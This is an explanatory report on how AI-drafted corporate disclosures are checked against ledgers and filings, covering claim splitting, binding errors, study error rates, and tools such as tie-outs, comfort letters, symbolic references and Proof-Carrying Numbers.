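# Checking AI-Drafted Legal Disclosures Against the Underlying Records

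## What does it mean for an AI-drafted disclosure to match the records?

A legal disclosure is a document in which a company reports facts about itself to investors, a regulator or a court. The law holds particular people responsible for it. A record is any data or document that a statement in the disclosure describes, such as a ledger, a contract, a figure from an earlier filing or the transcript of a call. People used to write disclosures from the records and then compare the two by hand. Language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write some drafts, and their sentences read just as smoothly when they contradict the records. Someone still has to compare the draft with the records before the disclosure goes out.

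### The documents and the people who sign them

In the United States, most of these documents go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. Public companies file annual, quarterly and current reports with it (Perkins Coie, *Public Company Handbook*). The annual report, Form 10-K, contains the audited financial statements and management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), where managers explain the results in words. The quarterly report, Form 10-Q, covers similar topics in less detail and is not audited. A current report, Form 8-K, announces a single event, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive. In May 2026, when quarterly reports were still compulsory, the SEC (2026) proposed letting companies file a semiannual report instead. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026) write in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for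 Public Companies* that the plan, if adopted, will be the biggest change to periodic reporting since 1970.

To sell shares to the public for the first time, a company files a registration statement, usually Form S-1, which contains the prospectus that buyers receive. Earnings releases are press releases with the quarter's results, and they often reach investors before the full report. Court papers (complaints, motions, briefs, sworn declarations) belong with these documents because lawyers draft them with the same tools and are also responsible for their contents.

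The 10-K carries the most signatures. Knopman, a firm that trains people for securities exams, lists the required signers as the company, the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the controller or principal accounting officer, and a majority of the board. Seven directors out of thirteen are enough, according to SEC staff guidance (2017), and directors may sign through a power of attorney, so a director's name can appear on a filing that someone else signed for them. An S-1 needs nearly the same signers. A 10-Q needs an authorised officer and a senior finance officer, an 8-K needs one authorised officer, and a court paper needs the lawyer on the case. Nobody signs an earnings release itself, but an officer signs the 8-K it is attached to. Discussing the cost of all this, Joshua White, the SEC's chief economist, told Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed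 Financial Filings* (2026) that "you have to verify it, you have to stand behind what it says".

### One sentence and its records

Larkmere Systems is a fictional software company. A language model has drafted this for the MD&A in its annual report:

> Revenue rose 10.9% to $412.6 million, driven mainly by subscriptions; no customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue.

Larkmere's ledger holds these figures:

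| | Year before | Year reported | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $201.4m | $214.0m | +$12.6m |
| Services | $170.5m | $198.6m | +$28.1m |
| Total revenue | $371.9m | $412.6m | +$40.7m |

Other files at the company show that the same owner controls two buyers, which paid Larkmere $27.1m and $19.1m during the year. They also show that $15.0m of the $28.1m growth in services came from one contract, which has since ended and which Larkmere does not expect to repeat.

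To check the sentence, a reviewer first has to split it into atomic claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false by themselves. Larkmere's sentence contains four: revenue was $412.6m, it had risen 10.9%, subscriptions supplied most of the rise, and no customer reached 10% of revenue. The first two are right, because the ledger shows revenue of $412.6m, and the increase of $40.7m from $371.9m is 10.94%.

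Finding the same digits in the ledger would not have established that. The binding of a number in a disclosure is the full statement of what the number refers to: the entity, the concept, the period, the unit and the scope. The 10.9% is the percentage change in revenue (rather than, say, orders or profit) for Larkmere as a whole from last year to this year. Subscriptions alone grew 6.3% and services alone grew 16.5%. Both figures are correctly calculated from the same ledger, but either would be wrong in this sentence.

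Companies already record part of this information in a form that programs can read. They tag reported figures with concept, entity, period and unit in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). In Larkmere's income statement, the tag on $412.6m would give a concept from a standard dictionary (revenue), the company's SEC identification number, the first and last day of the financial year, and US dollars. The tag on the subscriptions line would carry an extra label that narrows the figure to one kind of product. XBRL International's *UK probes AIs impact on corporate reporting* (2025) notes that digital reports also give language models more structured data to work from. But the SEC's tagging rules cover the financial statements and not the MD&A, so the 10.9% and the words "driven mainly by" in the drafted sentence have no tags.

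### Faithful, true and not misleading

A statement is faithful if it matches the record. Larkmere's third claim does not, because subscriptions added $12.6m of the $40.7m increase, or 31%, and services added the other 69%. The claim would still be wrong if the one-off contract were set aside, because services would then have added $13.1m, slightly more than subscriptions. The writer might have confused the size of a business line with its growth, since subscriptions are the larger business, at 52% of revenue.

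The fourth claim is harder to check because it matches the customer ledger but is still false. The ledger lists the two buyers as separate accounts with 6.6% and 4.6% of revenue, and no account reaches 10%. But "customer" has a technical meaning under ASC 280, the US accounting standard on segment reporting. The standard aims, in the words of EY's *Segment reporting* (2026), to let readers "see through the eyes of management". When a single customer supplies 10% or more of revenue, the company must disclose that fact, the amount, and the segment or segments that earned it. Entities under common control count as one customer, a point that the exam-preparation site Fatskills includes in its questions for accountants. The two buyers have common ownership and together paid $46.2m, or 11.2% of revenue, so Larkmere must disclose that it has a major customer. A reviewer could not have found this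 in the customer ledger alone, because the common ownership is recorded in a different file.

A draft can also be faithful to the record and still be false, if the record is wrong. Suppose a clerk at Larkmere had booked a January sale in December. The draft would repeat the ledger's total exactly, and the total would be false. Comparing the draft with the ledger tests only whether the two agree. Checking that the ledger describes what happened is the job of accountants, internal controls and auditors.

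Changing two words would correct the draft to read "driven mainly by *services*; *one* customer accounted for 10% or more of revenue". (The rule on major customers would still require the amount and the segment, which companies usually give in the notes to the accounts.) All four claims would then be faithful and true. Yet $15.0m of the growth, more than a third of it, came from a contract that no longer exists. Without that $15.0m, revenue would have grown 6.9%. An investor who reads "10.9%, driven mainly by services" could naturally but wrongly expect services to carry on in the same way. A statement that leaves that kind of false impression is misleading, even if everything in it is true. A separate body of cases addresses when the law forbids such statements. The contract appears in none of the four claims, so a reviewer who verifies them one at a time, however carefully, has no reason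 to look it up.

Only some gaps of this sort matter legally. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important in deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The difference between 10.94% and 10.9% is not material, but the difference between 10.9% and 6.9% could well be. Fraud also requires scienter, meaning that whoever is responsible for the statement intended to deceive or, in most US courts, was reckless. Comparing the Larkmere sentence with the ledger could not establish scienter, because the sentence would contain the same two errors whether a model or a tired analyst had made a mistake or a finance chief had wanted to hide the dependence on one buyer.

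### How much of this drafting models do

Outsiders cannot look up AI use in the filings. US companies have no specific duty to tell investors whether AI helped compile a report, according to Maurer's *AI Is Co-Writing Financial Reports. Here's Why That Matters* in the Wall Street Journal. In June 2025, lawyers writing in National Law Review's *Emerging Securities Filings and Disclosure Risks* still found it unclear whether companies were generating their MD&A with AI, and which ones. By that autumn, two companies had told Maurer about their plans. ON Semiconductor, a chip maker, had gone from asking a model for one paragraph to asking for a whole section of the MD&A, which an employee then edited. Hewlett Packard Enterprise was preparing to have its model write a first draft of its financial statements. In a straw poll of finance executives at an industry event in April 2025, 28% said they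 used generative AI to help prepare external reports, 16% said they used it extensively, and 57% said they did not use it at all.

The best-known claim comes from David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, who said in January 2025 that AI could complete 95% of an S-1 in a few minutes, a job that used to take six people two weeks. "The last 5% now matters because the rest is now a commodity," he added, according to Confino (2025), in *Goldman Sachs CEO says that AI can draft 95% of an IPO*. His remark describes what a model can do and does not show that anyone had filed a prospectus written this way. Goldman later extended an AI assistant to the whole firm, with a version for investment bankers, as Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs announces firmwide launch of AI assistant* reports. Also in January 2025, Alan Denenberg, a lawyer at Davis Polk, was less enthusiastic, saying that AI offers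 "a good starting point but not much beyond that", as quoted in Davis Polk's *Alan Denenberg discusses with The Information why IPOs still need humans*. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to the remaining work, since two wrong words out of nineteen in Larkmere's draft were enough to make half of the claims wrong.

Law firms' use of AI drafting tools becomes public mostly when it goes wrong. Since 2023, US judges have sanctioned lawyers for briefs that cite cases a model invented. We know from these sanctions that some lawyers draft with AI, but not how many.

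Researchers have also tried to estimate AI use by looking for statistical traces of machine writing in published text. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that, through September 2024, AI wrote or heavily modified about 24% of the text in corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire and about 16% on PRNewswire. Those figures cover press releases of every kind, and formal filings appear to have contained much less machine-written text in that period. In the risk-factor sections of US filings, where companies list what could go wrong, the research behind Esade's *When AI writes risk* found a 38% rise in AI-generated sentences after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. That relative rise is hard to interpret without the starting level, much of which must be detector error, since few companies had such tools before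 the launch. All these figures predate the models of 2025 and 2026.

Broad surveys of finance departments report much higher numbers. KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,013 senior finance leaders, reports that active use of AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 75%. These figures cover all finance work, including forecasting and planning, and KPMG warns that the questions differed between the two years.

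The most direct evidence on drafting comes from the UK. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which oversees accounting and audit there, commissioned Lancaster University to survey people who prepare company reports, between February and April 2026, and to conduct 39 interviews. In the FRC's *The use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in Corporate Reporting*, 39% of organisations report using generative AI in corporate reporting and another 31% are piloting it. Of the organisations using or piloting it, 61% draft narrative sections with it. These percentages come from a small sample. The FRC's *AI in corporate reporting* (2026) shows 103 respondents, of whom 70 answered the question on drafting, so the 61% is about 43 people. Financial companies, which tend to be further ahead in using AI, made up more than two fifths of the sample.

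The interviews suggest that "drafting" often means modest work, such as describing a chart or updating last year's text with this year's numbers. Larkmere's sentence could easily have been produced this way, with "driven mainly by subscriptions" left over from a year when it was true. Yet only 44% of companies in the FRC research make human review of AI output mandatory. Senior staff also reported AI drafting significantly less often than junior staff did. The FRC tentatively suggests that this is because senior managers often don't see first drafts. If so, some of the people who approve a report don't know that a model wrote parts of it.

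## How often do AI drafts depart from the records, and how?

Two of the four claims in Larkmere's sentence are wrong, which is far worse than a current model's usual performance. Some of the fullest measurements of such errors come from a similar kind of document, the memo in which an analyst sums up a company's quarter for investors. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 of these memos, covering 30 large public companies over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task from start to finish, in this case reading a folder of files and writing a report. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and qwen3.8-flash.

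Each agent received the company's official documents for the quarter: the 10-Q or 10-K, the earnings release and, where they existed, slides and call transcripts. It was told to use no other source. A program then extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and searched the same documents for evidence on each. It first tried to confirm that the evidence matched the claim in company, period, measure, accounting basis, scope and unit. It counted a claim as contradicted only if matching evidence directly conflicted with it, so a claim with no evidence either way did not count as an error.

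The agents did well by that standard. The documents contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of each agent's claims. Yet 37% to 41% of each agent's memos contained at least one contradicted claim. Human reviewers rechecked 200 of the contradictions, 50 per agent, and agreed that 188 were contradictions.

That review tested only for false alarms, so it could not find the errors that the program let through. A memo on Home Depot, for example, gives net sales of $39.7bn in its section on the latest quarter. The same section gives sales of $52.8bn for building materials, $51.8bn for decor and $48.6bn for hardlines. These add up to $153.2bn, almost four times the quarter's total, so they must be full-year figures. The program labelled all three claims "partially verified". More than half of the claims in the Claude agent's memos received that label or "unverified", so the true error rate could be well above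 1.28%.

Most of the contradictions were wrong numbers, from 61% for the GPT-5.5 agent to 88% for DeepSeek. Wrong growth calculations made up another 6% to 25%. The GPT-5.5 agent also made a distinctive error, stating 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the folder.

An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found four recurring patterns. Some memos described events from after the quarter as established facts, and the program tended to mark these claims "unverified" because nothing in the folder contradicted them. Others gave a figure the wrong sign or size, took a figure from the neighbouring row of a table, or confused two concepts, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow.

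### From one claim to a whole document

The gap between 1% of claims and 40% of memos is mostly arithmetic. If each claim has a probability *p* of being wrong, it has a probability 1 − *p* of being right. If errors also occur independently of each other, all *n* claims in a document are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one wrong claim is whatever remains:

> P(at least one wrong claim) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

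The Claude agent made 49.8 claims per memo and had an error rate of 1.28%, which gives 1 − 0.9872^49.8, or about 47%. Luo and colleagues include the formula only to explain the gap and do not use it for prediction, because errors may cluster. Setting its predictions beside the results shows how much they do:

| Agent's model | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos the formula predicts with an error | Memos observed with an error |
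|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.3% |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.1% |

DeepSeek's errors were spread across memos almost as if they were independent. The GPT-5.5 agent had the highest share of wrong claims but the lowest share of memos with an error, because its errors were clustered. Its 402 contradicted claims were in 133 memos, about three per memo, and 25 memos had six or more. Errors can cluster when a memo repeats a mistake. The Home Depot memo, for example, has seven contradicted claims but only four separate mistakes. It states three times that the company did not disclose its comparable sales growth, which the company reported as 0.8%, and it gives the same wrong figure for sales per square foot twice.

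Filings also give the same figure in several places. Larkmere's revenue would appear in the MD&A, the income statement, the notes and the earnings release, so one misread figure could produce several wrong claims.

A filing is also much longer than a memo. Suppose it makes 1,000 claims, in roughly 20,000 words at the memos' density, and a better model gets only 0.1% of the claims wrong, less than a tenth of the lowest rate in the memo study. The chance of at least one error is still 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. To bring it down to 5%, the model could get only about one claim in 20,000 wrong. If errors cluster, these chances would be smaller, but the average number of wrong claims would still be one per filing at a rate of 0.1% and about twelve at DeepSeek's rate of 1.17%.

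### Right number, wrong account

Home Depot's yearly sales, placed in a section about one quarter, are correct figures attached to the wrong period. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error "right number, wrong account" and measures it with 540 questions about 2,163 SEC documents. The questions cover financial statements (120), executives' deferred pay (200) and Form 13F (220), the quarterly report in which large investment managers list the shares they hold. Three agents, running on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, searched the documents, quoted the lines they needed, did any calculations and wrote a short report with citations.

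A scoring program then gave each numerical claim three separate verdicts. A claim passes on *value* if its digits match the cited source and its arithmetic is correct. It passes on *binding* if the number refers to what the claim says it does. It passes on *support* if the cited document is authoritative, such as a filing that no later version has replaced, and backs both the number and its binding. A claim that passes on value but fails on binding has the right number but misstates what that number refers to.

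| Agent's model | Pass on value | Pass on binding | Claims that fail any check | Right number, wrong account, as a share of failing claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 110 of 1,454 | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 92 of 1,347 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 345 of 1,568 | 68% |

The scorer has to keep the value and binding verdicts together for each claim, because the overall pass rates don't show how many claims have the right number but the wrong account. If 90 of 100 claims pass on value and 90 pass on binding, the number with this error is zero if the same ten claims fail both checks, and ten if no claim fails both.

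For one question, GPT-6 Astra had to find how many shares of Take-Two Interactive, a video game company, the Point72 group of investment firms held at the end of 2022. It answered 256. The agent copied that number correctly from a 13F report, but it is the holding of only one firm in the group. The group's total, which combines three firms' reports, was 2,854,645 shares.

Larkmere's claim about its customers is wrong in the same way, because it counts two buyers with the same owner as separate customers. In both cases each figure is correct, but the writer also needs to know which parties belong together to know which figures to add.

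All three agents did poorly on questions about a group's total holding. Only 42% to 48% of their claims on these questions passed on binding, compared with 88% to 100% on questions about a single firm's position, which is reported on the same form. Group questions were 11% of the test but produced 44% of the errors with a right number and a wrong account. In half of those errors, the agent gave one firm's own holding. The pass rates on group questions may also overstate the agents' ability, because in 24 of the 60 questions no other firm's shares counted that quarter, so an agent could have been right without adding anything up. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test covers only nine usable groups.

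The other parts of a binding fail in more ordinary ways:

- **Concept:** an agent gave ExxonMobil's *long-term* debt due within a year, $4,892m, as all of its debt due within a year, which was $4,955m.
- **Period:** an agent took the part of Microsoft's long-term debt that was due within a year from a first-quarter report and gave it as the figure for the end of the financial year.
- **Unit:** an agent read a JPMorgan pay table in dollars as if it were in thousands, which turned $542 into $0.54 million.

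Concept errors made up 64% of the total. An agent can also get the right answer from the wrong document. One correctly gave a 50% limit on deferred pay at Apple but took it from the wrong year's proxy statement (the document sent to shareholders before a vote), which happened to have the same limit.

An answer key would show that most of these answers are wrong, but a company checking a new draft has only the records. Its staff usually do a tie-out, matching each figure in the draft to a supporting document. If they check only that the digits appear in the document, they will accept the figure of 256 shares.

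The apparent size of the problem depends partly on how errors are classified. Zhu and colleagues count a wrong scale, such as thousands for dollars, as a binding error rather than a value error. They also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a wrong-concept error. Without claims whose only fault was a result calculated this way, cases of the right number attached to the wrong account fall to between 54% and 72% of the remaining failures, still a majority for every agent.

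The scoring program also makes mistakes. In its first version, 172 of 224 sampled failures were the program's errors rather than the agent's. Fixing these errors raised Claude's pass rate on binding from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. A financial analyst then compared 360 claims with the filings. When the sample is weighted to represent all the scored claims, about 20% of the claims the program failed on binding were right, and about 5% of those it passed were wrong. Because many more claims pass than fail, these mistakes slightly favour the agents overall. The program passes 90.6% of claims on binding, compared with 88.0% by the analyst's judgement. The analyst had seen labels from two language models before deciding, which may have influenced some of the judgements. The program also left 37% of Claude's claims unscored, mostly because it had no reference figure for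 the source Claude had cited.

### Where the errors begin

Agents rarely miscopy a number, so most errors must start earlier, when they choose which number to use. While designing a checker, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026, *FinVerify*) sorted wrong answers by the earliest cause of the error. They used all 190 answers marked wrong in a set of 357 from the Snorkel Agent Finance Reasoning dataset, where agents answer analytical questions in several steps.

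| Earliest cause | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, wrong or unsupported evidence ("source fidelity") | 145 | 76.3% |
| Wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation | 32 | 16.8% |
| Figures that are not comparable, such as different units | 8 | 4.2% |
| Wrong, outdated or unavailable period | 3 | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic, sign or accounting-identity error | 2 | 1.1% |

One agent took Walmart's income from the wrong table. It gave an 8.9% fall for the business outside the United States, but the correct figure was a 65.6% rise. Another calculated one segment's share of Caterpillar's revenue as 19.1% by dividing by the whole company's revenue. It should have divided by the revenue of the reportable segments, which gives 17.5%, and it had already retrieved both figures. Repeating either calculation would produce the same wrong answer.

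A language model sorted the answers, with one call for each, and nobody checked its labels. The 76% is therefore rough, but the labels would have to be very inaccurate for arithmetic to be the main cause. The memo study's larger share of wrong growth calculations, up to 25%, is consistent with this because its program labelled what was wrong with the finished claim. A growth rate can be wrong because the agent started from the wrong year's figure, which Guan and colleagues would classify under an earlier cause.

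### Why the rates differ

The error rates quoted for AI writing often come from tests of summaries. Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting AI errors, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles, including some on law and finance, using only the text of each article. Its detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the usual term for content that the source does not support. On 22 October 2026, according to *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), the rates for the latest xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

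These figures look much worse than the 1% to 2% in the memo study, but they are shares of summaries and not of claims. If a summary made ten claims and errors were independent, rates of 6.5% to 19.2% per summary would mean that only about 0.7% to 2.1% of claims were wrong. (Ten is a guess for the sake of illustration.)

| Source | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Claim | The documents contradict it | 1.2–1.8% |
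| Luo and colleagues | Memo | The documents contradict at least one claim | 37–41% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Scored numerical claim | It fails on value, binding or support | 7–22% |
| Guan and colleagues | Whole answer | The dataset marks it wrong | 53% |
| Vectara | Summary | A detection model finds it unfaithful | 6.5–19.2% |

The tasks also differ in difficulty. The memo writers had the right documents in front of them and could choose what to write about. NumTrace's agents had to find the evidence first, and its questions include traps, such as amended filings and a change of units in 2023. In a separate trial of the search step, six standard queries found everything needed for only 57% of the questions, so some wrong answers come from failing to find a document rather than misreading one. NumTrace also tested newer models than the memo study did, but given the differences between the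 tasks, its higher rate isn't a sign that models are getting worse.

All of these studies test AI as an outside reader, writing memos, summaries or answers from finished texts, and none tests a company's own filings. An employee who drafts an annual report with AI works from ledgers, contracts and internal files that nobody has prepared for publication, which could make the first draft worse than an analyst's memo. Colleagues then edit the draft, which should make the filed version better. Surveys of executives are weak evidence on either point, because executives can report only the errors that somebody noticed. The 1% to 2% is best read as a rough guide to how a model performs when it has the right documents, and at Larkmere it might not have the file on who owns the buyers.

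## How can each claim be tied to its source?

Companies matched drafts to records long before language models wrote any of the drafts. In a tie-out, staff number every figure in the document and keep a copy of the evidence for each one, traditionally in a binder with numbered tabs. The tab for Larkmere's $412.6 million would hold the ledger page that shows total revenue, and the tab for 10.9% would hold two years' totals and a calculation. A tie-out that covers only figures would have no tab for the phrase "driven mainly by subscriptions".

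### Comfort letters and verification notes

When a company sells securities, the underwriters (the banks that sell them to investors) usually want its auditor to check some of the figures. The auditor reports the results in a comfort letter, which is a customary condition for closing the deal, according to Gottlieb, Raja and colleagues (2026) in *London Capital Markets Execution Handbook*. The underwriters' lawyers circle the figures they want covered on a copy of the prospectus. They then negotiate how closely the auditor will check each one and list any circled figures left without a tick, as Korff and Castillo (2023) explain in *An Introduction to Auditor Comfort Letters*.

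The US rules are in *AS 6101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of public companies. It lets the auditor put a symbol beside each figure and explain in the letter what the symbol means. In the standard's example, one symbol means that the auditor compared the amount with financial statements in the registration statement and found that they agreed. Another means that the auditor compared it with a schedule or report that the company had prepared. A match with the company's own schedule is weaker evidence, because an error copied from the schedule into the prospectus would still be marked as a match.

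The standard also limits what an auditor may comment on. The information must normally come from records subject to the company's financial controls. That usually rules out floor space, order backlog and most headcounts, even if the auditor could easily count them. Auditors also may not comment on questions of legal interpretation, such as who beneficially owns shares. The auditor must state in the letter that they make no representation about whether the disclosure is complete, and that their work would not necessarily reveal material misstatements or omissions.

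An annual report has no underwriters, but a board can ask its auditor to do similar work on a 10-K under the PCAOB's *AI 27*, an interpretation of the same standard. At Larkmere, the auditor could tick the $412.6 million and 10.9% figures, but the board would not learn from those ticks that revenue grew only 6.9% without the one-off contract.

Comfort also depends on timing. A letter covers the auditor's work only up to a cut-off date, perhaps five days before the registration statement takes effect. Between the end of the year and the audit report, auditors are especially cautious about the fourth quarter. If their fieldwork is "substantially complete", they may be able to give negative assurance, a statement that nothing they saw suggests a problem. Otherwise, Gottlieb and colleagues write, they can only read and report on the monthly accounts for the quarter's first two months.

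London's verification notes cover words as well as numbers. They list every material statement in a document such as a prospectus, with its source, the person who verified it, the date, and any assumptions or gaps, according to LexisNexis' *Verification notes meaning*. Lawyers and the deal team compile the list as they draft. LexisNexis' *UK Main Market and AIM IPOs and Secondary Offers* says that a fact must be true, accurate and not misleading, while an opinion should be one that the directors hold.

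If Larkmere were preparing a London prospectus, its notes would need an entry naming the evidence for "driven mainly by subscriptions", but that evidence can be a colleague's word. Under one LexisNexis template for companies joining London's junior market, the notes should identify who has confirmed specific facts. A sales director who sincerely believed that subscriptions had driven the growth could confirm the claim, and the entry would look complete.

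### A provenance record for each claim

A provenance record holds much the same information as a verification note, in a form that software can search and recheck. Ahuja (2026) sets a sensible standard for these records in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, a scoring system for AI output in investment banking. Under that standard, a reviewer should be able to locate, read and confirm the source of each substantive claim, and a claim that nobody can trace fails even if it is correct.

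The company first freezes the records. It copies every file that the draft may rely on and computes each file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single digit produces a different hash. If someone posts a late adjustment to the ledger, the new export will not match the stored hash, and the company must recheck every claim that depends on the ledger. Zhu and colleagues similarly froze the SEC documents for NumTrace, using a hash that identifies the collection each time the software loads it. A matching hash shows only that nothing has changed, so the ledger may still contain mistakes made before it was frozen.

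Next, a person or a model splits the draft into atomic claims and notes where each one appears. This step needs its own check. If the splitter dropped "driven mainly by subscriptions", Larkmere would have records for only three of the four claims, and nothing in those records would show that one was missing.

The company then stores five things for each claim: the exact place in the frozen file that supports it, the binding, any calculation, the versions of the draft and the records, and the reviewer's decision. The full record for "rose 10.9%" might look like this:

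| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Revenue rose 10.9% |
| Place in the draft | MD&A, draft 3, first sentence on results |
| Frozen record | General ledger, exported 4 February, with the file's hash |
| First input | "Total revenue", year reported: $412.6m |
| Second input | "Total revenue", year before: $371.9m |
| Binding of both inputs | Larkmere Systems; revenue; full year; US dollars; whole company |
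| Binding of the result | Larkmere Systems; change in revenue; year reported against year before; per cent; whole company |
| Calculation | (412.6 − 371.9) ÷ 371.9 = 10.94%, rounded to 10.9% |
| Writer | Language model, with its version; no later edits |
| Reviewer | Assistant controller, 6 February: accepted |

The inputs have their own binding because a wrong growth rate would show up there. If the model had used the subscription figures, the record would show "subscriptions" in the inputs and "whole company" in the result. Zhu and colleagues likewise store both what the agent said a number referred to and what it refers to in the filing. They also log the first stage of the agent's work at which an error is visible, which helps show whether the agent chose the wrong line or misused the right one.

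The growth rate should be calculated from the ledger's full figures, not the rounded ones printed here. Two totals that round to $412.6m and $371.9m can give a growth rate anywhere from 10.92% to 10.97%, which could round to either 10.9% or 11.0%.

Filling in the record can reveal an error. To complete the calculation for "driven mainly by subscriptions", someone has to work out how much of the increase came from subscriptions, and the answer, 31%, shows that the claim is wrong. But a careless preparer could cite only the subscriptions line, $214.0m, and the record would look just as complete.

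The claim that "no customer accounted for 10% or more" is harder to record because no single line supports it. Its source is the whole customer list, together with the rule for deciding which buyers count as one customer. The list alone would support the false claim, but a field for the rule would give the reviewer a reason to ask who owns the buyers.

### Links made during drafting

The simplest time to record where a number came from is when it enters the text. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had language models write pointers in place of numbers. Their method, SymGen, gives the model data in which every value has a named field. For Larkmere, the model might write:

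> Revenue rose `{growth(total_revenue)}` to `{total_revenue.this_year}`, driven mainly by subscriptions.

Software then replaces each pointer with the value from that field, or with the result of a calculation, so the model cannot mistype the number. The software also keeps the link, so a reader can hover over the number to see which field it came from.

The researchers tested the pointers on 20 summaries of basketball games, which contain many similar numbers. Three of them judged whether each pointer referred to the right field for its sentence. The pointers were right 99.8% of the time with GPT-3.5 and 99.5% with GPT-4. A simple program that searched the finished text for each value in the data and linked every match was right only 35% and 46% of the time, respectively. Several players can have the same number of rebounds, so matching the number alone doesn't show whose it is.

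Company accounts are probably harder to work with than basketball data. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on filings, much newer models made more binding errors, although they also had to find the documents first. Pointers also made weak models write worse. On 32 questions about company finances, asked without worked examples, requiring pointers lowered GPT-3.5's share of acceptable answers from 94% to 66% and GPT-4's from 94% to 88%. Current models may well lose less.

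It is less clear whether the links help people find mistakes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people online and asked them whether game summaries matched the data. The researchers had planted errors in some summaries by replacing a link with one to a different field that had a similar value. People who could see the links decided 20% faster, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier, but they were no better at spotting the errors. This is discouraging because they could have seen the name of the wrong field by hovering over the number. The participants were not accountants, and professional reviewers might look more carefully. But a company that adds links to save time should not assume that it will also catch more errors.

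A wrong pointer can also go unnoticed when two fields hold the same value, because the text is correct whichever one the model used. The mistake appears when the values differ, for instance when Larkmere reuses the paragraph next year with new data.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, lets the model write the number itself but has software check it before it appears on the screen. Solatorio works at the World Bank, and the main example is a chatbot that answers questions about national statistics. The system stores each official figure as a claim with seven parts:

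> ⟨claim ID, indicator, entity, time, value, unit, metadata⟩

Larkmere's revenue would be ⟨rev-01, revenue, Larkmere Systems, year reported, 412.6, $ million, ledger version⟩. When the model writes the figure, it has to put it inside a tag that carries the ID "rev-01". The software looks up the ID and compares the written number *v* with the stored value *v\**. The company or the supplier of the data decides which of four matching rules to allow:

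| Rule | The number passes if | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | *v* = *v\** | $412.6 million |
| Rounded | *v* and *v\** are equal after both are rounded to *d* decimal places | $413 million, with *d* = 0 |
| Alias | *v* × *s* = *v\**, where *s* is an approved scale | $0.4126 billion, with *s* = 1,000 |
| Tolerance | *v* is within a set distance of *v\**, and the text has a word such as "about" | about $410 million, with a tolerance of 1% |

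The distance in the last rule is the larger of a fixed amount, δ, and a fixed fraction of the stored value, ρ|*v\**|. The rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers. With *d* = 0, it would also accept "$413.4 million", since 413.4 and 412.6 both round to 413. A company could prevent this by requiring the written number to equal the rounded record.

A number that passes the check gets a "verified" mark with a link to its source. A tagged number that fails gets a warning, and a number without a tag gets no mark. This design is fail-closed, meaning a number counts as unverified until it passes. The model cannot produce a mark by typing a tick, because the display software adds the marks and ignores such symbols in the text.

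Investors reading a filing would not see these marks, so a company that wanted the same protection would have to hold back the draft until someone had dealt with every unmarked number.

Solatorio proves several properties of the system. The most important is soundness, which means that any number the system marks as verified matches a claim in the stored set under the chosen rules. The proof is short because the software marks a number only after finding such a match. So a model cannot get an invented number marked as verified unless it happens to match a stored claim.

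The theorem does not guarantee that the stored value or the sentence around the number is true. None of the four rules compares the words of the sentence with the indicator, entity or time in the stored claim. Suppose the model wrote "Subscription revenue reached $412.6 million" and attached the tag for total revenue. The number would match and get its mark, even though the sentence presents the total revenue figure as subscription revenue. This is a serious limit, because the matching rules protect against value errors, and binding errors like this one were much more common in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

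In Larkmere's actual sentence, the system would mark $412.6 million as verified. It would not mark the 10.9%, because it does not yet check figures derived from other figures, though Larkmere could calculate the growth rate separately and store it as its own claim. The system also could not check the sentence's two false claims. "Driven mainly by subscriptions" has no number to tag, and the "10%" in the claim about customers is a threshold from an accounting standard that matches nothing in the ledger.

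A reader could easily take the mark as approval of the whole sentence, a risk Solatorio acknowledges. The PCAOB addresses a similar risk in comfort letters by barring vague words such as "check" and "test" unless the letter describes the work behind them. A label such as "matches the ledger" would be more accurate than "verified".

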